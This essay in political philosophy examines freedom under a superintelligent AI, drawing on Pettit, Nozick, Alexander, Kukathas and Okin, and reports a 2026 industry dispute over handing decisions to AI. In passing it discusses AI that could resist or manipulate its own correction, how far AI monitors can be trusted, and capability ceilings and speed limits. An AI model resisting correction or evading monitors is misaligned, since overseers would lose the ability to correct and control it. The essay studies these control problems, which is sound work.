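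One reply is to build the AI so that it can't act against us. Sparrow agrees that this would preserve human freedom, but he doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, or that a machine with its desires fixed in advance would count as an agent. Luck has a good answer to the second doubt. Most people couldn't bring themselves to want to torture a child for fun, but they are still agents.

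Sparrow also worries that fixed limits would make mistakes permanent, as happens to Sledge. His humanoids are completely reliable, and nobody can correct them. People would therefore need a procedure for changing the limits, but whoever controlled that procedure could misuse it. Constitutions face the same difficulty, and many countries deal with it by requiring large majorities or the agreement of several institutions to amend them. A similar arrangement might answer Sparrow's worry if the AI could not block or manipulate it, but nobody knows how to guarantee that.

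Another reply relies on consent. Sparrow imagines an AI that asks people what they want, listens to their discussions and then carries out their decisions, much as a Hub does. He again objects that nobody could stop it if it ignored them. Agreeing once is not enough. Underhill's neighbours accept free help and then can't send it away, and their children never agreed to anything. Consent would matter much more if people could withdraw it, but that requires limits the AI can't override.

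A harder case for Sparrow is a ruler so good that it would certainly never turn on us. He admits that this case strains republican ideas of freedom, but says people would still be subject to the ruler's will. Luck points out that Pettit himself wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the kind of republic he recommended. Luck also borrows an argument about parents from the philosopher Anca Gheaus. Parents have power over their children that the children can't check, but removing it entirely would damage the care and intimacy that children need, so perhaps some domination is worth having.

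The comparison only partly supports Luck, because children grow up and their parents' power ends, while people in the Culture never outgrow the Minds. Luck doesn't claim that adults need an AI as children need parents, and he isn't confident that a real superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

The *Arbitrary* is a better test of Sparrow's view. In 1977 it could have overthrown any government on Earth, and nobody could have resisted. If the power to interfere is enough for domination, everyone on Earth became less free when the ship arrived. Yet nobody flattered it, feared it or changed their plans because of it. Luck similarly thinks it would be odd to hope that there are no benevolent aliens who could interfere with us but would do so only when it was right.

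Sparrow could reply that a girl whose father has secretly sold her is a slave even before she finds out. That is true, but her buyer intends to use his power, while the *Arbitrary* is going to leave. It seems more natural to say that the people of 1977 were in danger without knowing it than that they had lost their freedom. On that view, the bus driver is worse off than they were mainly because the AI runs her society and she has to take it into account.

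Even people who care only about the likelihood of interference have reason to want a check on a friendly AI. Suppose the AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of turning against people. Someone who lives another 40 years has about a 96% chance of never seeing this happen, but for someone who lives another 1,400 years, the chance is only about 25%. An AI that cured ageing would have to be far more reliable than any human government for its subjects to trust it for the rest of their lives.

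### Having no important part to play

A person might trust the Minds and still not want to live among them. In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky compares the Culture to Narnia, the magical country in C. S. Lewis's children's books. Four children are supposed to defeat the White Witch, but the lion Aslan does it, and could have done it without them. Yudkowsky asks whether you would prefer the Culture's wealth, health and freedom without any Minds to take the leading role. If so, the Minds are a drawback, even if they never do anything wrong.

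Banks knew that his characters might feel useless. Many take comfort in the good works of Contact, which let them feel that their civilisation is helping somebody. Yudkowsky thinks this isn't enough, because a Mind could do any of the work better and faster, and one day there may be nobody left to rescue. Gurgeh complains in *The Player of Games* that individuals no longer matter, and that this is why everyone is so comfortable.

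Most people have never had a leading role in history, though. The bus driver didn't have one when she was driving buses, and on a full Orbital she would have one vote in 50 billion even if there were no Minds. But she could lose the chance to be useful on a smaller scale, if everyone she might have helped could get better help from a machine. Her friends may still want her company, and she can still enjoy finding a rock that a Mind could have found in a second. Whether that is enough probably varies a lot from person to person.

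Yudkowsky objects to putting greater minds in charge of events that people want to shape themselves. The existence of such minds doesn't trouble him, since he thinks the universe probably contains many already. He would rather keep superintelligences out of people's affairs, or create future people who don't mind being overshadowed. People already alive could gradually become more intelligent and then decide for themselves what other minds to create.

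One reader replied that people would want to do this at different speeds, and that whoever went fastest would soon overshadow the rest just as a Mind would. A speed limit would restrict that person's freedom for everyone else's sake. Another argued that humans need something like the Minds to protect them from people who want power. If both readers are right, ordinary people could keep an important role in events only if something stronger than any of them stopped the most ambitious from taking over. Tegmark's gatekeeper does something close to this.

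## Many communities under one AI, with a right to leave

An AI that did slightly more than Tegmark's gatekeeper could keep the peace between communities with different rules and help people move from one to another. Monks and libertines could each have the society they wanted, and people would only have to agree on how to live side by side. Political philosophers worked out this arrangement with human governments in mind. They disagree mostly about how much the central power should do and whether people could really leave.

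### Nozick's framework for utopia

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) asks the reader to imagine a world to live in, with whatever inhabitants they like. Each inhabitant can then do the same and leave for the world they have imagined. Nozick calls a world an "association" if anyone may leave it, and an "east-berlin" if some of its people may not. An association is stable if none of its members can imagine another lasting association they would rather join.

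A tyrant couldn't hold a stable association together. If everyone else in a world had to serve the tyrant, they would prefer the same world without the tyrant and would move there. Any smaller group that could do better on its own would leave too.

Competition for members also determines what each person gets. Say a village would be 12 units better off with a baker. It won't give her more than 12, because the villagers would then lose by admitting her. If it offers her 8, another village that values her equally can offer 9, and the bidding continues until she gets about 12. Nozick concludes that each member of a stable association receives their marginal contribution, meaning how much better off the others are for having them. He calls the argument intuitive and concedes he hasn't shown that any stable association exists.

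This is bad for a man who would add 2 units to a village but needs care that uses up 5. In the thought experiment he could imagine into existence people who valued him more, but nobody can do that in reality, and Nozick admits that your actual neighbours "will not constitute your best fan club". Nozick also says that if every available community has rules a person dislikes, other people don't violate his rights by declining to help him live differently. He would presumably say the same about someone no community will admit.

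A village could still admit the man out of kindness. Its members could give away part of what they receive, or they could adopt another principle, such as equal shares for anyone who comes. Everyone would have to accept that principle, because those who didn't would leave. With nine members who each add 12 and one who adds 2, equal shares are 11, so the nine give up only 1 each. With five of each kind, the shares fall to 7, and the more productive members give up 5 each. The most welcoming village would attract people in need and risk losing the members who support them.

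Advanced AI would put many more people in the man's position. Once machines baked better bread, the baker would add almost nothing to a village except her company. Nozick points out that belonging to a community can benefit a newcomer greatly without making the others worse off, so likeable people might find a home almost anywhere. People without charm or friends would have the most trouble finding one.

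An income that moved with each person would help people who cost a community more than they add. If a man costs a village 3 more than he adds, the village would still gain 1 by taking him if he could pay it 4. Nozick holds that a state may not force one community to support another, so an ordinary tax couldn't fund this income. His objection would be much weaker if the money came from an AI that everyone owned.

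### Scott Alexander's Archipelago

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) imagines that a wizard reveals an unknown group of islands. Any group large enough to start a colony gets a free ship. Conservative Christians found a community that bans sexual deviance, libertarians found one with no business regulation, and people who want to lose weight found one where nobody may leave doughnuts lying around. Most communities have a charter, and newcomers join only if they agree with it.

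The central government does more than Nozick's. The communities pay for its army, which it uses only against invaders and other serious offenders. It stops pollution that harms other islands. It also lets each community decide how much outside information to receive, so nobody can broadcast pornography to people who came to get away from it.

The central government's most important task concerns children, who never agreed to the charter. In Alexander's example, the Christians have a daughter who turns out to be a lesbian atheist. She can go to the government's nearest embassy and get a free flight to another island, and the army punishes anyone who tries to stop her. Every child must also take a class from a government representative about the other communities and how to reach them. The first one listed is the capital, which admits anyone, so the man whom no village wanted could at least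 go there.

One problem with free movement is that parents could use one island's expensive schools and then move away to avoid its taxes. Alexander would charge such people extra tax after they left. He would send the money to the central government, because it would be wrong to make people subsidise a community that oppressed them.

### What an AI at the centre could do

A superintelligence could do most of these jobs better than a human government, but some of them would give it a great deal of power.

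| Task | What it could improve | Power it would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing war | Stop an attack early, with few deaths | Nobody could resist it |
| Preventing harm across borders | Trace pollution or disease to its source | It would decide what counts as harm |
| Helping people leave | Move and house anyone within days | It would know who was unhappy |
| Teaching children about other communities | Fit the lesson to each child | It could influence what every child wants |
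| Blocking unwanted information | Filter exactly what a community asks it to | It could hide things from everyone |
| Providing new land | Build habitats in space | It would choose who got a new community |

The AI might help most by providing new land. Alexander doesn't think his scheme is practical today, partly because no empty frontier is left. With enough room, a few hundred people who disliked every existing community could start another.

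An AI that controlled only armed force could still take over all the other tasks whenever it liked, because it could defeat any community. Nozick leaves out how to control the central authority, because he has nothing to add to what others have written about checks and balances. That omission is reasonable for a human government, but much less so for a superintelligence. The right to leave wouldn't help, because the same AI would have power over every community. Thompson's rival AIs come closer to giving people a choice of ruler, though people can only move from one taker to another.

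Teaching and filtering would give the AI a less visible kind of power. Nozick saw a similar problem in his thought experiment, where you could imagine people whose greatest wish was to be your slaves and who would never leave. He therefore forbids you to design people in ways that you know will make them want to stay, but allows effects you don't know about, since you can't exploit them. A superintelligence that taught every child would know a great deal about how its lessons shaped what they wanted, so it could fill any community it liked with people who sincerely chose to be there. It would be safer for people from other communities to teach the class, even if they did it less well.

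By deciding what counts as harm, the AI could also end up deciding almost everything, because almost any decision affects somebody else a little. If the bus driver's community votes to dam a river that runs entirely through its own land, the AI has no reason to interfere, but if the river continues into the next community, the AI has to judge how much water each side needs. The communities' freedom would therefore depend on how broadly the AI defined harm.

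Alexander once held a similar central position in an online game. An earlier version of his essay describes how about two dozen players designed societies under a world government with superhuman powers. Alexander gave himself absolute power, with a democratically elected player as a figurehead, though anyone could stop playing. The game faded after a year or so. He blames this partly on the bad luck of losing several major players at once, but he also says he tried to shape the story more than some people were comfortable with.

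### Should the centre protect people inside a community?

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas would give the centre even less to do than Alexander would. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he makes freedom of association the basic principle of a free society. Groups can run themselves as illiberally as they like, as long as people may leave. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, Norton's (2003) review of the book, describes Kukathas's example of a Muslim fisherman in Kelantan, Malaysia. The fisherman knows little of the world beyond his village and has never questioned his beliefs, but he is comfortable and proud of his skill, and he has family and friends. Kukathas thinks he may have a greater interest in being protected from challenges to his way of life than in examining it.

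Kukathas sets out the difficulty with his own view in *Two Constructions of Libertarianism* (2009), which compares two imaginary societies. In one, the Federation of Liberty, nobody may use force except in self-defence or on behalf of someone who has asked for help. Communities leave each other alone, and some might hold people against their will or even keep slaves. A slave could ask outsiders to rescue her, but they would have no right to enter the community to find out whether she wanted rescuing.

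In the Union of Liberty, outsiders may step in wherever people lose their freedom without consenting. That requires a court with the final word on what freedom means. Kukathas expects the most powerful groups to take over the court and impose their own view on everyone. He reluctantly prefers the Federation, and points out that a strong central authority may not even prevent slavery, since the United States allowed it under what he considers the most libertarian constitution ever written.

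Kukathas also relies on the long history of failed state interventions, which Norton takes as a reason for caution but not for ruling out intervention. A superintelligence that could free a slave without hurting anyone would have much less excuse for not doing so. But the danger of capture would be greater. Nobody could bribe such an AI once it was running, so powerful groups would try to control its design, and the winners might never lose power.

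Kukathas says there is no third option, but the Union doesn't have to enforce a complete theory of freedom. Alexander's government enforces only a few rules inside each community, above all that anyone may leave. Officials would still have to judge whether somebody had threatened the daughter or just begged her to stay. That seems much easier than judging whether a whole community is free, and it gives the centre fewer excuses to interfere.

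Recent AI papers that expect people's values to stay different, such as *Positive Alignment*, don't settle who should keep the peace between communities. The blog Survey & Range traces the archipelago idea through Nozick, Kukathas and Alexander, among others, and says that consent "grossly" complicates it. People have to be able to leave, but many who have the right to leave can't really use it.

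### Who can really leave

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that a right to leave is often of little use to people who grew up without money, schooling or ties outside their community, and that these people are often women. A girl of 17 may have learned to cook and pray but not to do arithmetic. If she knows nobody outside and everyone she loves has told her that women who leave come to a bad end, she probably won't leave, even though the law allows it.

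Even good laws inside the community might not be enough to make women equal. Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, contrasts Okin with the philosopher Will Kymlicka, who wants minority communities to respect basic liberties and equality between the sexes. Okin agreed with much of this, but thought that many cultures keep women subordinate through habits too subtle to legislate against. For example, a law requiring schools to admit girls can't make a father as proud of his daughter's exam results as of his son's.

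The society outside the group also matters. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, argues that theorists have overlooked how the state itself makes people vulnerable within minorities, and so have missed options that would suit women and girls better. A woman whose people are despised everywhere else may have nowhere safe to go. Kukathas himself, in *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), says that a right of exit depends on the group, the person's position in it, and the society she would enter.

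Norton thinks leaving is a real option only if everyone gets an education and can find a livelihood elsewhere. A superintelligence could provide both. It could teach a girl arithmetic in a few months and give her a home and an income on the day she left her community. Longer lives would also make starting again easier to bear. Five miserable years would be an eighth of the remaining life of someone with 40 years left, but less than half of one per cent for someone with 1,400. But if the girl's mother and sisters refused to speak to her, the AI could not give her those relationships back.

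Ties like these keep people in place even when moving is easy. Alexander notes that Americans can move between fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, but few do so for political reasons, because they have friends, families, jobs and houses where they are. This suggests that a community could get somewhat worse every year and keep nearly all its members. It doesn't prove that the right to leave fails, since most Americans may not dislike their state enough to move.

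Nozick saw part of this problem. He thinks "don't join" is a much better answer than "leave" to someone who dislikes a community's rules, because a person who has lived there for years has put down roots. He suggests that people who join should sign a contract that entitles them to compensation if the rules change, which could pay for a move. That protects people who chose the community as adults, but not the girl, who was born there and never signed a contract.

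Alexander also hopes the threat of leaving will improve life for those who stay. Factory owners who mistreat their workers will have to reform once the workers start moving to the cooperative down the road. But this works only while the owners need workers. If robots ran the factory, the owners might be glad to see the workers go. Easy exit can also make things worse for some people. If a village depends on one rich member's income, he can get his way by threatening to move, while a bus driver who made the same threat would have no such influence. In an automated economy, people without property would need a vote in their community as well as a way to leave it.

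### People who refuse the technology

Some people will want no enhancement and no contact with AI. Nozick's framework would leave them "free to stagnate if they wish". Alexander would let a community that rejects modern technology keep out televisions. In his game, each society chose its own level of technology, and the world government kept it at that level and protected it from the others.

A farming community that refused AI would still depend on it for protection. Neighbouring communities would have drones, and only the AI at the centre would stop them from taking the farmers' land. The farmers could go their whole lives without speaking to a machine, but they could lose everything if the AI stopped protecting them. In Pettit's sense, the AI would dominate them as much as it dominated anyone else.

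Under Christman's test of autonomy, whether people freely chose to be left behind depends on how they came to refuse what others accepted. A farmer who refused a cure for ageing after visiting a city and talking to people who had taken it would easily pass the test, but a farmer whose elders had told him the cure was poison would not.

People who refuse can also lose more the longer they wait. A woman might turn down the cure at 30 and reconsider at 70. If the cure halts ageing without reversing it, and her yearly risk of death stays at 2%, she can expect about 50 more years. At 30 she could have expected 1,400. For her refusal to remain a free choice, someone would have to repeat the offer every few years and explain how much she had lost by waiting, though repeating it every week would put pressure on her.

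When she changes her mind, she should get the cure. It costs almost nothing to copy, and withholding it would only punish her for her beliefs. It is harder to decide how much money she should get. If everyone else has received a share of the AI's output for 40 years, she may come back with nothing to a very expensive world. The centre could keep her share in trust while she was away. Others might object that she had done nothing to earn it, but in a fully automated economy they would not have earned their shares either.

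### What refusers owe their children

Parents who refuse a technology also refuse it for their children, and how much that matters depends on the technology. Children don't die of old age, so a community could withhold a cure for ageing until they were 18 and do them very little harm, as long as they could then choose it for themselves. But a child with leukaemia can't wait that long for treatment. Norton would have the state step in when an association denies medical care to children, and remove the children if their parents won't meet minimal standards. That seems right even when a community sincerely objects to the medicine.

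Enhancement raises a harder problem if it works only in early childhood. Suppose a treatment before the age of three makes people far more intelligent. If parents refuse it, their daughter can never have the life it would have made possible, but if they accept it, she might never be content on the farm. They can't wait until she is old enough to decide. The best a central power could do might be to require treatments that prevent serious disability and let parents decide about the rest, though some children would grow up to resent the decision either way.

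The children also need to know about other ways of life. Nozick says somebody must make sure they learn about them, and foresees that a strict community won't want its young people to hear about a much freer one a hundred miles away. Alexander's class would be compulsory despite such objections. In a community that refuses AI, a human teacher with a few books could give the class, and perhaps take the older children on a visit. The parents would lose some control over what their children believe, but they could still keep machines out of their homes. Kukathas points out that communities even disagree about when childhood ends, so a common age for choosing would be one more rule imposed from the centre.

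People could also give up the right to change their minds. Nozick believed a free system would let someone sell himself into slavery. He accepted that if everyone signed away their freedom, the framework would stop working until the next generation came of age. Where people live for 1,400 years and have few children, that wait could be very long. Kukathas suggests in a note that people may not be able to give up their liberty permanently, since someone who signs such a contract can always break it, though he may owe compensation. Kukathas's rule suits long lives better, because a person of 20 can't know much about what she will want at 900.

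## The 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI

Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks humanity could lose control of its affairs through ordinary business competition, without ever agreeing to it, unlike Nozick's man who signs a contract selling himself into slavery. Ball argued this in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026 and in an essay based on it, *The Silent Consensus*, which OpenAI published with a note that the views were his own. About five weeks after the lecture, the heads of the largest AI companies were publicly accusing one another of wanting to hand society to machines, or of only pretending to object.

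### How competition could remove human managers

Ball imagines a company whose AI systems do almost everything, including research, negotiating contracts, investing and manufacturing. The company does these things better than rivals in which people work with AI's help. If people only slow the business down, its managers and owners have a strong incentive to "take their hands off the wheel". If this happened throughout the world economy, people would lose control of commerce, and markets might come to serve machines' goals as much as people's.

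This could happen even if the managers were still useful. Suppose an AI approves contracts and a manager paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes checking each one, so each check costs the company $10. She catches one mistake in every thousand contracts, and each mistake would have cost the company $5,000, so a check saves it $5 on average. The company is therefore $5 better off per contract without her. If each mistake would also cost somebody outside the company $10,000, each check would be worth an average of $15 to society, more than it costs. But a company that kept her would have higher costs than its rivals unless the law required them to keep such managers too.

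Ball says machines that valued people highly might make them rich, a few people might hold extraordinary power over everyone else, or everyone might be equally powerless. In each case, what he calls human primacy would be over. He calls this expectation a silent consensus because people in the AI industry rarely state it. Not all of them welcome it. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he told his audience, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

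He doesn't think it is inevitable. If you had described today's AI to a believer five or ten years ago, he said, they would probably have predicted much higher unemployment than there is now. This is good evidence that believers expected AI to displace people faster than it has. It is weaker evidence against the mechanism, which starts only when people cost a business more than they contribute. If the manager caught one mistake in every 400 contracts, each check would save the company $12.50, and she would keep her job until the AI made fewer mistakes.

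Ball had made a similar argument about governments in August, in *These Parchment Barriers*. Like Drago and Laine a year earlier, he warned that AI could let rulers govern without people's cooperation. Ball is unusual in making this argument while working at a company trying to build the technology.

### What Axios reported and what Amodei denied

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published by Axios on 25 November, Madison Mills (2026) reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should give up some decisions to superintelligent AI. Her sources said some employees agreed that people would, and often should, hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. They reasoned that once AI could cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to let it would be irrational or even unethical. They compared handing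 over authority to giving up driving once self-driving cars were safer.

The sources were anonymous, so it is hard to know how many employees held this view or how much authority they had in mind. The article calls the view common but attributes the consensus only to "some employees". An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

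Mills also cited an old Anthropic slide, revealed in a lawsuit, with the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* attributes it to Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, and quotes more of the text, in which the phrase appears in brackets within a question about the company's vision for a better world. This shows that somebody senior had the idea in mind, but not that he recommended it.

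Most of the other evidence came from Amodei's remarks. In February he had told *The New York Times* that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to people. Mills also cited his passage about AI systems rewarding people, which he had offered as one speculative possibility. But she noted that he expected that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions than AI.

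Amodei replied on X the same day, calling it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In the post, which NDTV Profit reproduced, he wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubts that they are right, but thinks people should refuse to give up self-determination even if they are. He said this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". It doesn't depend on the AI being unreliable or unkind, so it would also rule out a benevolent machine government, as Sparrow's objection to kind masters does.

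He then said his critics were confusing government with automating particular tasks, such as driving, designing a cancer drug or writing software. His view of that kind of automation was "mixed". He thought more of it would save many lives, but he might want to limit it where it put people out of work too quickly or let AI build its own successors without real supervision. People might also want to keep doing some things themselves even if a machine did them better.

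The Straits Times reported that he had not addressed his earlier remarks, but he did address one that Mills had cited, his statement that democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons. He replied that Anthropic had risked its future by refusing to let anyone use its existing models for such weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), the Pentagon blacklisted the company in February after a fight over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

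Amodei's rivals had already said they opposed a handover. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay" with one. Sam Altman had said earlier that month that curing cancer in exchange for losing all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch". Amodei accused some unnamed chief executives of "vibes-based" positioning, meaning that they repeated slogans about human control while selling much the same products as everyone else. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, sided with Amodei against the slogans.

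Altman, Wang and Amodei all publicly oppose government by AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, suggests that the divide may be narrower in practice than in rhetoric, which seems right. Elon Musk's prediction that people will become "like pet Labradors" is bleaker, but it doesn't mean he recommends that outcome.

### A ceiling and a speed limit

On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposed a handover and set out OpenAI's proposal to limit how intelligent a superintelligence may become relative to people. They argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Companies would also have to show that they had adequate safeguards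 before their models crossed each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, they would have to show they could monitor what a model was doing.

To measure capability, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* words that actually came next, then

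perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

If a model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, its perplexity is (1/16)^(−1/2) = 4. Its average uncertainty is the same as for a choice between four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity has serious weaknesses as the basis for a limit. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology news site that cites TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains from letting a model reason step by step. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its system more capable by letting it reason for longer. Perplexity also doesn't measure how far a model is ahead of people. Language models overtook humans at predicting the next word years ago, when they still couldn't do most office jobs.

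The limit also depends on whose abilities count as human capabilities. Suppose a hundred people enhance their brains and can then follow AI reasoning that nobody else understands. If the limit is based on the most capable people, AI could advance far beyond what the other eight billion understand, and they would have to trust the hundred. If it is based on the average person, it might hardly move. OpenAI leaves society to decide this, and how far superintelligence should exceed people, if at all. InfoCom adds that the company did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would have.

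Amodei had published his own proposals a few hours earlier, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants American law to require companies to assess the risks of a powerful new model before they train it or use it internally. Government-approved testers could stop a release, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as its employees. Companies would also have to meet stricter safety standards as their models became more capable. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* describes a further proposal, a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build a more capable one. Amodei compares this to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

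With a 90-day wait, at most about four generations of models a year could each help to build the next. A 60-day wait would allow six, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted voluntarily would allow 26. The rule limits how often these steps happen but not how large each one is, and it has no end point, so even a 90-day wait would allow 40 steps over ten years. A country could adopt both a waiting period, which gives people time to find mistakes, and OpenAI's ceiling, which is meant to keep AI within human reach.

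Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued in the meantime, so the company did not lose all of that time. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that this was a real sacrifice. Each company claims to have slowed down on its own and wants rules that would make its rivals do the same.

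### When automated tasks add up to a handover

| | Automating tasks | Handing over government | Limiting capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | People should use AI to extend their own abilities | Opposed | May require giving up some liberal principles |
| Amodei | Often desirable, with limits on job losses and on AI building its successors | Opposed | Safety tests and a speed limit, but no fixed ceiling |
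| Altman and OpenAI | Desirable when it gives people more power | Opposed | A ceiling relative to people, which can rise |

Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is clear for a single car or drug, but less clear for the work governments do. A ministry might let an AI decide claims for disability benefit, then choose which tax returns to audit, then draft the budget. Each step could be a sensible way to save money, and a minister would still sign everything. But after twenty years, the ministry might have no staff who could write a budget, and the minister might not understand the one she was signing. The AI would then be governing in practice, even though parliament had never voted for a handover.

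Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's similar worry that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. The danger is that people would have the right to overrule machines but wouldn't know when to use it. A useful test of whether a society has delegated a task or handed it over is therefore whether people could still take it back and do it tolerably well.

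Amodei would leave some choices about which tasks to automate to governments and companies and others to individual consumers, rather than have a single decision-maker settle them all. That protects people's options, since someone who wants a human doctor can look for one. But Ball thinks people could also lose control this way. If most customers choose a cheaper company run by AI, a competitor that keeps its human managers may go bankrupt, even if most of its former customers would have preferred an economy that people still ran. Amodei's proposed laws address this problem in AI development but not in the rest of the economy.

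Obsolete, a publication critical of the AI industry, objects to Amodei's idea of democracy. It argues that a democratic process would first ask whether to build a technology that could replace most human work, and that Amodei went ahead without asking. In a CBS interview in September, he said he was open to joint oversight by several elected governments but was unsure about handing the technology over to them. He expected that to take years, although he thinks very powerful AI could arrive in 2027.

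This objection is partly persuasive, because the public doesn't have much self-government if a company decides when it may have a say. But Amodei has a good reason not to give one government sole control, since a government could misuse the technology as easily as a company could. And no country's voters could have stopped AI development on their own, because it would have continued elsewhere.

### Whether anyone has a workable plan

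Opposing a handover is easier than explaining how people would stay in charge of something much more intelligent than they are. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues on his blog, thezvi, that no AI company can explain it. He calls the plan to let AIs take charge "handoverism", and thinks most company leaders know that it is unpopular and not a good solution. He says they talk about democracy instead and hope that somebody, perhaps a wiser AI, will think of something. Not building superintelligence is the only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad as a handover.

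People at the companies admit part of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, has outlined a way to keep people in charge. People would use AI to monitor other AI and keep aligned systems far enough ahead of misaligned ones that the misaligned ones could never endanger the world. Mowshowitz notes that Barak expects this to fail on the current path because capabilities are advancing too fast. The plan would need a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

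Barak's plan also depends on people being able to trust the AI monitors. If one monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions, three independent monitors would together miss only 0.1%. But if they share training data and a blind spot, all three could miss the same 10%. The near-identical answers that language models gave to thousands of dilemmas suggest that independence would be hard to achieve. Monitoring also helps only if people can still switch off a system when they find a problem.

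Altman and Brockman come close to Mowshowitz's position when they write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future. They call on every leading company to make the same commitment. But they don't specify what evidence would make them stop, which makes it harder to hold them to it. Without such a test, a company could honestly believe at every stage that it still had control, and discover its mistake only when it could no longer stop.

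Not building superintelligence is a clearer plan, but it would be similarly hard to enforce. Every capable company and country would have to comply, and somebody would have to detect cheating. People would also have to give up the cure for ageing, or at least wait longer for it. Mowshowitz is right that nobody has shown how people could control a superintelligence, but that doesn't mean a ban would hold. A temporary limit, to give people time to look for a better plan, might be easier to agree on than a permanent one.

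Some people building AI would apparently welcome outside limits. Ruxandra Teslo, whom Mowshowitz quotes, describes people in Silicon Valley who want somebody to stop them but feel unable to stop on their own. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon says that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but organisations that hand more of their operations to AI have kept succeeding. The mechanism Ball described is therefore also affecting the people he was warning.

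### Would the remedy leave AI to a trusted few?

Preventing a handover to machines could concentrate power in a few people's hands instead. At Harvard, Ball said that if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned. *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a hostile review of the lecture in the Harvard Salient, says this might involve the government and the industry agreeing to stop making the most dangerous kinds of AI, restrict knowledge about AI to a trusted few, and perhaps nationalise the industry. Companies would get incentives to comply, because an outright ban might drive the work underground. The review concludes that taxpayers would be paying a monopoly, probably including OpenAI, not to destroy their world.

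Ball might not accept this summary, and *The Harvard Crimson* presents his remark about liberalism as conditional. But the problem is real, and it is awkward for someone who considers concentrated power the largest long-run risk from AI. If only five companies and one government understood the strongest systems, nobody else could check whether the companies and the government were keeping their promises. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's third route to a coup begins with this kind of exclusive access.

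The companies had already fought over access during the summer. In June, the American government used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline for nearly three weeks after finding a security weakness that Anthropic considered less serious than the government did. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* suggests that this may have been the first time the government had to decide who could use dangerous AI capabilities, and criticises the lack of clear rules for the decision. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) notes that Amodei had called earlier that month for the government to have the power to block or reverse the release of dangerous models. The government then used a similar power against Anthropic without agreed standards of evidence.

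The dispute widened in July, mostly over open-weight models, which anyone can download, change and run. A company can't take one back after releasing it. A Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, had just come close to the best closed models. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, organised a letter urging Washington not to restrict open models, and Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI signed it. Anthropic was the only leading AI company that declined. Amodei said he had never wanted to ban open models and called the less capable ones "a public good", but he wanted compulsory safety tests and tighter controls on the chips that help China build powerful models.

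Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes the argument as being about whether it is safer to spread powerful AI or contain it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wanted everyone to have a "personal superintelligence", so that a handful of companies and governments couldn't control the future. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body, funded by the industry and supervised by the government, to test models before release. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking Washington to develop international tools for slowing AI down. Altman tried to support both sides. OpenAI signed Huang's letter, and Altman said OpenAI researchers had helped write the petition.

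Spreading access wouldn't make people equally powerful. Suppose the bus driver has the same superintelligent model as a large company, but she can afford to run only one copy and the company can run a million. She would benefit greatly from excellent legal advice and medical care, but the company could still outbid and outplan her. Much of the advantage comes from owning chips and factories, as in Trammell and Patel's automated economy. Open access also helps anyone who wants to make a weapon, and others would need enough warning and equipment to defend themselves.

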